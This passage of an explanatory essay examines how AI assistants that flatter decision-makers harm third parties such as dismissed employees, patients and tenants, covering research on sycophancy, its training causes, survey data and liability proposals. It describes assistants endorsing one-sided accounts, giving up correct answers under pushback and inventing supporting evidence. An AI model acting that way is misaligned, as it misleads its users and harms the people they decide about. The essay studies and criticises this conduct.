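# Who bears the cost when an AI flatters the person making decisions about others

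## How flattery of one person becomes a cost to another

AI sycophancy is the tendency of an AI assistant to agree with, praise or side with its user beyond what the facts support. Researchers have mostly studied its effects on the user, who may leave a conversation with a false belief or too much confidence. But managers also ask assistants about employees, doctors about patients, landlords about tenants and teachers about students. If the assistant wrongly approves a decision about one of these people, the harm falls on that person. Economists call this an external cost, or externality, meaning a cost of a transaction that falls on someone who took no part in it.

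Suppose a manager already wants to dismiss an employee. The manager tells a chat assistant about three missed deadlines and a curt email, and asks whether dismissal would be reasonable. The manager doesn't mention that the employee spent those weeks covering for a colleague on leave. The assistant replies that the manager has been patient, calls the pattern serious, endorses dismissal and offers to draft the letter. The employee receives the dismissal letter and never learns about the conversation.

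British employment lawyers already warn their clients about this situation. Rhodes and Hornsey (2026), in *Generative AI and dismissal*, advise managers to keep generative AI out of any judgement of guilt, because it works from the material a manager supplies and may return a summary that omits context. The law firm Howard Kennedy adds that the employee cannot influence the prompt, even though different wording could produce a very different answer. The chat may also be gone by the time a tribunal claim reaches trial, which often takes more than 18 months, because many users delete old chats and some organisations delete them automatically.

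In March 2026 a Delaware court ruled on a real case with a similar outline. Krafton, the publisher of the game PUBG: Battlegrounds, had bought the studio Unknown Worlds and would owe a further $250 million if the studio met financial targets. According to Fortune (2026), the judge found that Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, used ChatGPT to engineer the removal of the studio's head, Ted Gill, to avoid the payment. The court ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill after what Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* calls a "ChatGPT-informed termination", and The Next Web (2026) reported a settlement in July. Few dismissed employees have that much money at stake, or a lawsuit that reveals the chats. Kim also asked for a strategy and got one, which is a different fault from flattery, because a chatbot can serve its user's goal too well without getting any facts wrong.

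### What counts as sycophancy

Researchers agree that sycophancy matters but disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and then asked 106 experts to rate 24 descriptions of model behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Of these experts, 94.3% called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems. Their averaged ratings distinguished the 24 behaviours very reliably (0.96, where 1 is perfect), but a single expert's rating had a reliability of only 0.18. The experts gave the highest score to a model that abandons a correct answer once the user pushes back. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, while deference through tone or avoidance of critique was close to neutral, at 0.21.

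The same confusion affects measurement. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark that counts how often a model gives way to a factual rebuttal, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which scores emotional validation and acceptance of the user's framing.

Whether three missed deadlines justify dismissal has no checkable answer, and an assistant can favour the manager by listing the grounds for dismissal and leaving out the alternatives. The experts counted this as sycophancy, rating implicit support for a user's position about as highly (1.20) as open agreement (1.13). Ye and colleagues found fewer papers on implicit support in matters of opinion (16) than on open capitulation over checkable claims (44).

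Their scheme also sorts every behaviour by whether it favours the user's position or the user as a person, which leaves no category for the person under discussion. A California bill, SB 1119, has the same gap because it defines excessive sycophancy as behaviour likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice", which leaves out effects on the employee.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) offers a test that separates flattery from legitimate help. A reply counts as sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the reply shifts toward that cue, and the shift damages what the paper calls epistemic integrity, which includes grounding in fact, scrutiny of premises and mention of relevant alternatives. The test has so far been piloted on only 48 items, but it fits the example well. The manager's wish to dismiss the employee is the cue,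 and the assistant's endorsement is the shift. The reply damages epistemic integrity because it doesn't ask about the employee's side or mention a warning as an alternative. If the manager had heard the employee out, reached a decision and then asked for a clearly worded letter, the assistant could have written it without sycophancy. Such help can still hurt someone, as it hurt Gill, but making the model less flattering would not prevent that harm.

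Flattery by an AI assistant is a separate problem from discrimination by scoring software. A tenant-screening program computes a score from an applicant's records, and the score is the same whether or not the landlord likes the applicant. The US Government Accountability Office has noted that renters may struggle to understand such decisions, and that federal agencies have acted against screening companies for using inaccurate or outdated data. A sycophantic assistant may have no records about the tenant. Its answer depends on what the user wants, so an audit that compares outcomes across groups of applicants could miss the fault.

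Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, whether or not it flatters them. It makes sycophancy more dangerous because a manager who over-trusts the assistant will mistake their own opinion, reworded more fluently, for an independent one. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy.

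### Why models flatter

Developers usually train an assistant in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to answer requests from example conversations. Then, in preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the favoured kind. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a second model on the comparisons and uses its scores as a reward.

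The affected person has no part in rating the AI's replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes who does the rating for two public datasets. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. On Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, the users vote. So in the dismissal example, raters would judge the reply only from the manager's position.

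For several years, researchers mostly blamed preference training for sycophancy. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants. They also found that people, and models trained on people's choices, often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer. In a survey of experts by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% agreed that preference training is the primary cause.

There is also a theoretical argument for how a slight preference could grow. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised case with unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation. In that limit, the probability of answer y to prompt x after training is proportional to

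π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here π₀ is the model before this stage, r is the reward, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to π₀. As a made-up example, if agreeing gets 0.2 more reward than disagreeing and β is 0.1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e², or about seven. Real training falls short of this ideal, but the paper's experiments confirmed the direction of the effect.

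Two studies from the autumn of 2026 complicate this account. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three small open models, testing the copies their developers had published from each stage of training. In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Tülu 3, for instance, scored 47.5% on social sycophancy after pre-training, 74.5% after fine-tuning and 73.7% after preference training. Fine-tuning also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training.

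Human preferences could still be a cause. Large commercial models that had themselves gone through preference training generated a sizable part of the fine-tuning data, so some of the flattery may have come from them. Larger models may also develop differently.

In a study done at Meta, Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the preference data. They counted only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, since telling a user that a true claim is true is not flattery. For each dataset, they measured how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. It was often widest where agreement was appropriate.

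One exception was invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, where the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. People voting on Chatbot Arena seem to have liked hearing that they were right. In the dismissal example, a manager's unfair account of the employee is such a claim.

The Meta team also found pressure from other sources. Some developers replace human raters with an AI judge that follows written criteria, and criteria meant to reward "social harmony" or "supportiveness" can reward deference instead. In a test on one small model, 20 sets of such criteria produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than their opposites did, although the team had picked values likely to show the effect. Personalisation had a larger effect, as placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97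 points across 14 models, from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic, so these numbers measure how sensitive the models are to them, not how often the problem occurs in everyday use. Still, an assistant that stores notes about a manager has similar context.

Responsibility for flattery depends partly on its cause. If it comes from raters' tastes, developers can say that they gave people what they wanted. That defence is weaker if it comes from developers' choices of fine-tuning data, grading criteria and memory features, and Yang and colleagues draw this conclusion about training data. Developers may also have little reason to fix the problem, because sycophancy drives engagement, according to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did.

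### Who is exposed, and how often

An employee can lose a job because the assistant confirmed a manager's one-sided account and nobody asked for the employee's side. A patient can go home with an undetected blood clot because the assistant agreed with the doctor's first guess that the chest pain was anxiety. A tenant can lose their home because the assistant assured a property manager, already irritated by late rent, that refusing to renew the lease was fair. A student can miss a place in an advanced class because the assistant supplied reasons for the low mark a teacher had proposed.

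Nobody has counted the cases in which an AI's flattery of a decision-maker came at a cost to someone else. Surveys can at most show how many decision-makers use AI when making decisions about others, and the best survey data are on doctors and teachers.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of responding US doctors used at least one AI application in their practice. (The association's more prominent figure of 81% includes doctors who were unsure which tools their practice offered.) Much of this use is only indirectly related to decisions about patients. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% of doctors used AI to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The diagnosis figure does not separate chat assistants from specialist software.

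Only a minority of teachers use AI for grading. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), a probability sample of 545 US teachers, found that 62% had used AI for their work and 15% of those had used it for grading or written feedback, or about 9% of all teachers. In the OECD's international data for 2024, about a third of teachers used AI for work and a quarter of those used it to assess or mark, or roughly 8% of all teachers. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* reports from a 2026 Gallup survey that 58% of US public-school teachers receive no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback.

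The official figures for managers cover algorithmic management tools, meaning software that instructs, monitors or evaluates staff, rather than chat assistants. The OECD found that 90% of US managers work for firms that provide at least one such tool. *Employee-leader AI use gap persists*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports Gallup's finding that 55% of US managers used AI at work for any task in late 2025.

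There seems to be no official or academic figure for how many managers consult an assistant before dismissing someone, and vendor polls are a poor substitute. Resume Builder surveyed 1,342 US managers in mid-2025 and reported that six in ten relied on AI for decisions about their direct reports, and that 64% of those used it for terminations. ChatGPT was the main tool for 53% of the managers using AI, according to The Hill's *Managers are using AI to determine raises, promotions, layoffs*, so this poll at least concerns chat assistants. But its six-in-ten figure is hard to reconcile with Gallup's, because together they would mean that more managers used AI to judge their staff than used AI at all. A poll by the company Headway found lower numbers, with 33% of managers using AI for feedback or reviews and 31% using it to resolve team conflicts, according to TechRadar's *Your boss might be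 using AI to write your performance review* from October 2026.

There is no good figure of any kind for landlords. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, track the share of US real-estate workers who use generative AI in their jobs, but their question does not mention tenants. A trade study described in *AI on the Rise* found that most property managers who use AI rely on general tools such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. Another vendor survey, in IT Brief UK, covered only commercial landlords. The most concrete evidence is a guide from the National Association of Realtors, which suggests that a property manager ask ChatGPT for an "empathetic but firm" email to a tenant who is behind on rent. Drafting that email is very different from deciding on an eviction, though a manager could ask ChatGPT about either.

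People disagree about who should bear the cost when an assistant wrongly approves a decision. Some say developers should, because they build the flattery into the product and profit from its use. Others hold the decision-maker and the organisation deploying the assistant responsible, since they chose to consult it and could have checked the facts. Advocates for affected people want them to have rights of their own, such as a right to know that a decision-maker used an assistant and to contest the result. Sceptics see no need for a special rule, because existing law on dismissal, malpractice, housing and education already applies to a bad decision, however it was made.

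## The view that developers should pay for the harm

The case for making developers pay comes from the economics of pollution. A company that supplies a flattering assistant earns money from users and their employers. If the flattery leads a user to wrongfully dismiss an employee, the employee loses income at no cost to the developer. Supporters of developer liability argue that companies will spend too little on preventing flattery as long as other people bear the loss.

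### Pigou, Coase and Calabresi

The English economist Arthur Pigou set out the general problem in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). One of his examples was a railway whose engines throw sparks that burn the woods beside the track. If the railway doesn't compensate the owners, it will run more trains and take fewer precautions than it would if it owned the woods. Pigou proposed charging the producer for the damage, for instance through a tax equal to the harm. The railway would then fit spark guards wherever they cost less than the fires. For AI assistants, the charge could be a tax on developers or court-ordered damages.

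Ronald Coase replied in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that such a charge may be unnecessary. If the parties can bargain at no cost, they will settle on the cheapest solution whoever the law holds responsible. A landowner who expects to lose $300 of timber would pay the railway $20 for a spark guard. The law determines who pays for the guard, but the railway fits it either way. Coase knew that real bargaining is often too expensive, and he wanted courts to take that into account.

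In the dismissal example, the employee can't bargain because they don't know that the manager consulted an assistant. They have no reason to offer anyone money and don't know whom to approach. If they ever find out, it will be too late to negotiate anything but compensation. A trade union could negotiate rules on AI in advance, but most tenants, patients and students have nobody to do this for them.

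Coase's argument also weakens the case for making developers pay. The developer and the employer already have a contract, so they can bargain fairly cheaply. If the law made the employer pay, the employer could demand a less flattering assistant. If the law made the developer pay, the developer could raise its price or insist that a second person review every dismissal. Pigou and Coase therefore give good reasons to take the cost off the employee, but not to put it on the developer rather than the employer.

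In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, now known as the least-cost avoider. In a 1972 article, he and Jon Hirschoff made the test easier for courts to apply. Under their version, a judge decides which party is better placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result, without having to work out the right precaution.

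Supporters of developer liability think the developer is best placed to prevent the harm. It can test a model before release and correct a fault once for all its customers, while each manager would have to learn to spot flattery separately. But this is a factual claim that economic theory can't establish.

### How often the developer must pay

An invented example shows how the incentive works. Suppose that 4% of the dismissals managers discuss with a neutral assistant are wrongful, and that flattery raises this to 5%. Each wrongful dismissal costs the employee $30,000. The external cost of flattery per decision is then

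(0.05 − 0.04) × $30,000 = $300.

Suppose also that the developer could remove the flattery for $20 per decision, leaving society $280 better off each time. A developer that always pays for the harm would save money by removing the flattery, but one that never pays has no financial reason to remove it.

A developer would pay in only a fraction of cases, because the employee has to discover the conversation, connect it to the dismissal and win a claim. If the developer pays in 10% of the cases its flattery causes, it expects to pay $30 per decision, so it spends the $20 to fix the fault. At 5%, it expects to pay only $15, so it leaves the fault alone. The employees' losses are the same in both situations. The developer saves money by fixing the fault only if it would otherwise pay in more than about 6.7% of cases, which is $20 divided by $300.

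Economists therefore propose multiplying damages when detection is rare. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell recommend setting damages at the harm divided by the probability that the injurer has to pay for it. At a probability of 5%, the developer would owe $600,000 in each case it loses, which brings its expected payment back to $300 per decision.

| Share of cases in which the developer pays | Expected payment per decision, ordinary damages | Does prevention at $20 save it money? | Damages per case that restore the full $300 |
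|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $300 | Yes | $30,000 |
| 10% | $30 | Yes | $300,000 |
| 5% | $15 | No | $600,000 |

In this example, anything above $40,000 per case would make prevention worthwhile at 5%. But a court doesn't know what prevention costs, and the full multiplier gives the right incentive whatever the cost.

Multipliers are hard to apply because someone has to estimate how many cases never come to light, and because US constitutional law limits punitive damages, the sums awarded on top of compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. The $600,000 award includes punitive damages of 19 times the $30,000 in compensation, but an earlier ruling, *BMW v. Gore* (1996), leaves room for higher ratios when an injury is hard to detect.

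Causation is harder to prove. Of every 100 dismissals in the example, five are wrongful, and four of those would have happened with a neutral assistant too. Without further evidence, each of the five employees has a 20% chance of being the one whom flattery harmed. Civil courts usually require a claimant to show that their account is more likely than not, so all five would lose and the developer would pay nothing. If the court made the developer compensate all five in full, it would pay five times the harm it caused. Awarding each employee 20% of their loss, or $6,000, would make the developer's total payment equal the harm it caused, but courts rarely divide damages in this way. If someone has kept the chat log, it could help to identify the employee whom flattery harmed.

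A tax would avoid these disputes, since nobody would have to identify individual victims. But the government would need to know how much harm flattery does on average, and no study has measured how much it raises the rate of wrongful dismissals.

### Konigsberg's model of flattery as an externality

In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) argues that developers who measure only what happens to users will underinvest in preventing flattery, because much of the harm falls on people the user later talks to. Konigsberg supports this with a mathematical model of two conversations about a true claim.

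In the first conversation, an undecided user talks to a chatbot for 50 rounds. In each round she voices an opinion on a claim, and the more she believes the claim, the more likely she is to support it. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it says whatever would most strengthen the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to invent evidence. Otherwise it honestly reports one of its two pieces of evidence, chosen at random. The user then updates her belief using Bayes' rule, the formula for how a rational person should respond to new evidence.

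In the second conversation, she talks for ten rounds to a listener who never used the chatbot. She is sincere, but her belief colours what she reports. If she gives the claim a probability p of being true, the chance that any one of her reports supports it is

0.4 + 0.2p.

The listener treats each report as ordinary evidence. Konigsberg compares how strongly listeners believe the truth, on average, after the user has talked to a flattering chatbot and after she has talked to an impartial one. Konigsberg calls the difference "contagion".

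Konigsberg states three propositions about contagion. It is positive at any sycophancy rate above zero, and it never falls as the rate or the length of exposure rises. A wary user, who knows that the chatbot may flatter her and allows for it, passes on less distortion than a naive user, but still some. The same is true of a user whose chatbot can choose which true facts to mention but can't make anything up.

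The proofs skip some of the algebra, and the effect sizes come from 120,465 simulated runs. At a sycophancy rate of 0.8, 44.5% of naive users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood, and naive users' listeners had an average belief in the truth 9.8 percentage points lower than with an impartial chatbot. Fewer than 0.2% of wary users became that sure, but the average for wary users' listeners was still 9.4 points lower. Where the effects were large, wary users passed on roughly 85 to 95% as much distortion as naive users did. When the chatbot always flattered, restricting it to true facts cut the effect on naive users' listeners from 11.4 points to 1.6.

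Konigsberg concludes that warnings and user education protect users far better than they protect everyone else. Konigsberg calls for changes to training and for institutions that make developers' incentives reflect the harm to society, but doesn't propose a particular liability rule.

The contrast between self-protection and protection of others depends partly on how the paper measures each. A user counts as deluded only if she is at least 99% sure of the falsehood, so someone who is 90% sure counts as protected. Contagion depends on her average belief, so smaller errors count too. The contagion measure also treats missing information as distortion. A wary user who learned to ignore a chatbot that always flatters would stay at about 50%, a reasonable belief for someone with no evidence. Her listener would still end up less well informed than if the user had consulted an honest chatbot, and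 the difference would count as contagion in the model.

Konigsberg suggests the result occurs because listeners discount a naive user's wild claims but trust a wary user's moderate ones. The model doesn't include this either, since its simulated listeners don't discount anything. When a wary user talked to a chatbot restricted to true facts, contagion was too small to detect in 800 runs per setting. This weakens the claim that measures aimed at the conversation can't be enough, although the developer would have to impose the restriction.

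The model's agents are idealised, as Konigsberg acknowledges, and real people don't update their beliefs by formula. A bigger obstacle to applying the model to managers is that it describes how beliefs pass to a listener, while a manager imposes decisions on a subordinate. An employee can lose their job without believing the manager's account. The model better fits a human resources officer, or an appeal panel that hears the manager's account without knowing that an assistant shaped it. The relevant figure for dismissals is how often flattery makes a manager confident enough to act, which could happen at well below 99% confidence. The paper doesn't give that figure.

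### The comparison with credit rating agencies

Developers might have reason to limit flattery even without liability. An economic analysis of sycophancy published at Bowdoin College in the US argues that an information provider's authority depends heavily on its reputation, and that AI models risk becoming redundant if users can no longer tell what is genuine.

Credit rating agencies long made a similar argument. They rate bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and since the 1970s the large agencies have charged mainly the borrowers, although investors rely on the ratings. The agencies maintained that inflating ratings would destroy the reputation that made them worth buying.

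Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974, which created a natural experiment. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While Standard & Poor's still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it started charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those expected to bring in higher fees.

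In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Tang also found signs of inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of other debts. A leading agency had often given its top grade to a larger share of a security than its own main model supported. The securities with the largest gaps were later downgraded the most. In 2015 Standard & Poor's agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US government and a group of states, long after investors had taken their losses.

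This evidence suggests that a paying customer can distort a judgement that other people depend on, even when the provider has a reputation to lose. But an issuer already knows its own finances and wants a good rating to impress somebody else, whereas flattery misleads the manager who receives it. A wrongful dismissal can also cost the employer money, so some employers may prefer an assistant that disagrees, whatever individual users like. And an issuer can take its business to a more generous agency next time, while a chat subscription rarely depends on one answer.

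Investors can also see a rating, compare it with another agency's and later check it against actual defaults, whereas the employee never sees the assistant's reply and no public record shows which dismissals were wrongful. If reputation failed to protect investors, it is unlikely to do much to protect employees who don't know that an assistant was involved.

### Who supports developer liability, and where the bills stand

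Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, proposes in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* (2025) that a provider should be liable when its chatbot gives advice that would make a human adviser liable. He makes an exception for licensed professionals who use a chatbot in their work, and holds them responsible for any errors. Under this proposal, a doctor whose chatbot agreed with a wrong diagnosis would be responsible for the error. A manager doesn't need a licence to dismiss someone, so the exception wouldn't obviously apply.

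The most detailed proposal in Congress is the US Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025. Its sponsors had other victims in mind. Their summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, accuses AI companies of putting speed to market before safety and cites the deaths of teenagers who had used chatbots. But the bill's wording is broad enough to help a dismissed employee in several ways:

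- Harm includes "financial or reputational injury", so the employee wouldn't need a physical injury to sue.
- A developer is strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, meaning liable however careful it was, even to someone who never bought the product.
- The employee would have four years to sue from the time they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. That matters to someone who learns about the conversation late.
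- Developers couldn't use their contracts or terms of service to waive rights under the Act or unreasonably limit their liability.

The bill would also direct most of these claims at the developer. If the deploying organisation asked to be dropped from the case, the court would have to agree, as long as the developer was before the court and able to pay. This would not apply to organisations that substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The rule covers only claims under the Act, so the employee could still bring an ordinary dismissal claim against the employer.

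An employee would still find it difficult to win. A court would have to accept that flattery is a defect, and an employee who alleged a faulty design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative existed. Differences between models, such as those the Meta team found when it added user profiles, would help show this. Causation would be harder to prove, because the bill keeps the more-likely-than-not standard. The bill lets a court infer a defect from the kind of incident that ordinarily results from one, but wrongful dismissals were common long before AI, so a dismissal would not by itself suggest a defect.

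The bill has made little progress. It went to the Judiciary Committee, according to Longterm Wiki's *S.2937*, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists its status as "Introduced". It would apply to harm that occurred before it became law, and the National Law Review notes that this could raise due process concerns.

Other federal proposals are newer, and most of them target different harms. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages released in March 2026, comes closest to covering the dismissal example. It would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Stone, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for developers that concerned "catastrophic risks", according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms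 to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). The negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A bill from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy covers hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. An AI that flatters a decision-maker can harm third parties. But Trahan's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the draft as a response to harm caused by AI agents, which can take actions themselves. The draft may not cover an assistant that only advises a manager.

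The Trump administration wants to rely on existing law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks favour holding developers financially responsible, and think current liability laws would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that few precedents show who has to pay, partly because both the developer and the user shape what a model does. It is also uncertain whether existing negligence law protects someone who never used the system.

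Some policy proposals would instead protect developers from liability. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) contrasts liability, the "stick", with a "carrot" that would give companies immunity in return for outside audits and greater openness. Under such a deal, employees would lose one way to get compensation, and would benefit only if auditors examined how models advise people about others.

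The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. A patient injured partly because of a defective AI assistant could therefore have a claim under it, but an employee who lost only wages would not.

### Whether developers can foresee the harm

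A developer can object that because people use a general-purpose assistant for almost anything, the developer can't foresee what a particular manager will ask about a particular employee. This is partly right, since the developer had no way of knowing that the employee missed deadlines while covering for a colleague. Even a candid assistant can only ask for the employee's side, and the manager may not give it.

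Product liability doesn't normally require a manufacturer to foresee the individual accident. MacCarthy points out that chatbots respond to questions in ordinary language, so companies can expect people to ask for legal and medical advice and act on the answers. Managers' questions about staff are just as predictable, and employment lawyers already warn managers about asking chatbots such questions. Sycophancy is also a well-known fault, and researchers have published dozens of papers on it. MacCarthy thinks a disclaimer shouldn't remove liability, just as a carmaker couldn't escape it by announcing that its brakes sometimes fail.

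The AI LEAD Act takes a similar approach. Strict liability would cover any reasonably foreseeable use or misuse, and the bill's definition of a product's design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors". A developer therefore couldn't escape liability just because it never intended its model to flatter. A claim that the developer failed to warn would be harder to prove, because the claimant would have to show that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it.

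If developers are liable only for foreseeable harm, a company can benefit from not looking for it. LawAI, a research institute, recommends that Congress create a duty to test for emergent capabilities, along with duties to monitor and report harm after release. It also wants the costs to fall on those responsible and most able to prevent harm, which is close to Calabresi's principle. For flattery, the duty to test could mean giving a model one-sided accounts of employees or tenants before release and checking whether its replies include a request for the other side's account.

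The objection is stronger when developers might withdraw useful advice. In the invented example, suppose a candid assistant reduced wrongful dismissals from 4% to 3% by talking managers out of some bad decisions. Employees would gain $300 per decision, but the developer would receive none of it. If the developer faced heavy damages for bad advice and earned nothing extra for good advice, it might stop its assistant from discussing employees at all, and managers would go back to deciding alone.

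Lawmakers can reduce this risk by charging developers only for harm that a better design would have avoided. The AI LEAD Act does this for most claims about faulty design by requiring the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative. Its strict-liability provision has no such requirement, so a cautious developer might still decide that advice about employees isn't worth the legal risk.

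## The view that the decision-maker and their organisation should answer

Unlike any developer, the manager in the dismissal example can ask the employee why the deadlines slipped. The manager also chose which facts to type in, worded the question and was free to ignore the answer. On this view, an assistant is one more source of advice, and whoever acts on advice should answer for the result.

People who make decisions about others usually already owe them duties. An employer has a contract with the employee, a doctor has a duty of care to the patient, and a landlord has a lease with the tenant. The AI's developer has no such relationship with the employee, patient or tenant, though negligence law might still give it a duty to them.

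Calabresi's test can point to the employer as easily as to the developer. In the invented example, the developer could spend $20 per decision to prevent one wrongful dismissal in every 100 decisions. Suppose hearing the employee's side costs the employer $50 of a manager's time per decision. That is more expensive, but it could also prevent some of the four wrongful dismissals that would have happened with a neutral assistant. If it prevented two of the five wrongful dismissals in every 100 decisions, it would save employees $600 per decision.

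Claims against the employer are also easier to prove than claims against the developer, because the employee has to show that the dismissal was wrongful but not that a chatbot caused it. If the employer paid for every wrongful dismissal, it would bear the full $300 that flattery costs per decision and, as Coase's argument implies, would have reason to demand a less flattering assistant. In practice the incentive is weaker, because many employees never sue, and the employer can act on it only if it can tell which assistants flatter.

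### How existing law assigns responsibility

In medicine, the main way to hold a doctor responsible is a claim for professional negligence. English courts have compared a doctor's conduct with what a responsible body of doctors would accept since *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), and since *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) that body's opinion must also withstand logical analysis. American courts apply a similar standard of care. If every competent doctor would have tested a patient with chest pain for a blood clot, a doctor who diagnosed anxiety and sent the patient home was negligent, whether or not an AI assistant agreed with the diagnosis. The standard could shift if relying on AI assistants becomes normal practice.

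The hospital usually pays as well. Under vicarious liability, an employer answers for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The US Supreme Court applied this principle to housing in *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), so a property company can be liable when its agent discriminates against a tenant.

In dismissal cases, the employer is normally the defendant from the start. A British tribunal hearing a misconduct case asks whether the employer genuinely believed in the misconduct, had reasonable grounds and carried out a reasonable investigation. A manager who consulted a chatbot but never spoke to the employee would struggle to show that the investigation was reasonable. Most private-sector employees in the US have no equivalent protection. They work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid,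 including a bad one that an assistant endorsed. Students have even less protection, because American courts have generally refused to hear claims for "educational malpractice".

Discrimination law applies to the decision, whatever tool the decision-maker used. Title VII, the main US statute on employment discrimination, forbids employers to dismiss people because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and has no exception for decisions made with software. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces it, advised employers that they could be liable for discriminatory selection tools even if an outside vendor had built them. The agency removed that guidance from its website in January 2025, but the statute has not changed. Britain's Equality Act makes employers liable for discrimination by their staff at work, even if they did not know about it, unless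 they took all reasonable steps to prevent it.

Professional and government bodies have taken the same position. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the authorities that license US doctors, stated in 2024 that doctors are ultimately responsible for their use of AI and accountable for any harm that results. England's Department for Education has told schools that responsibility for a document stays with the person who produced it and their organisation, whatever tools they used.

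Developers agree with this view, which is in their interest. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 required users to check output before relying on it. They also forbade using output about a person to make decisions with a legal or material effect on that person, such as decisions about employment, housing, education or medicine. The manager broke these terms by asking ChatGPT whether to dismiss someone and acting on the answer. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy required a qualified professional to review output in certain high-risk uses. This review does little against flattery if the reviewer is the person the assistant has just flattered.

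### Cat's paw liability

Decisions about employees often pass through several people, and a court may have to decide whose motives count. The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an army reservist. Two of his superiors, Janice Mulally and Michael Korenchuk, resented his military duties. Mulally gave him a written warning for breaking a rule that, by his account, didn't exist, and Korenchuk later reported that Staub had disobeyed the warning. Linda Buck, the vice president of human resources, wasn't hostile to reservists. She relied on Korenchuk's report, read Staub's personnel file and dismissed him. When he complained that Mulally had invented the grounds for the warning, Buck didn't ask Mulally about it.

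A jury awarded Staub $57,640. An appeals court overturned the verdict because Buck had looked into the matter herself, and the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by eight votes to none. It held an employer liable when three conditions are met:

- A supervisor does something out of hostility to military service.
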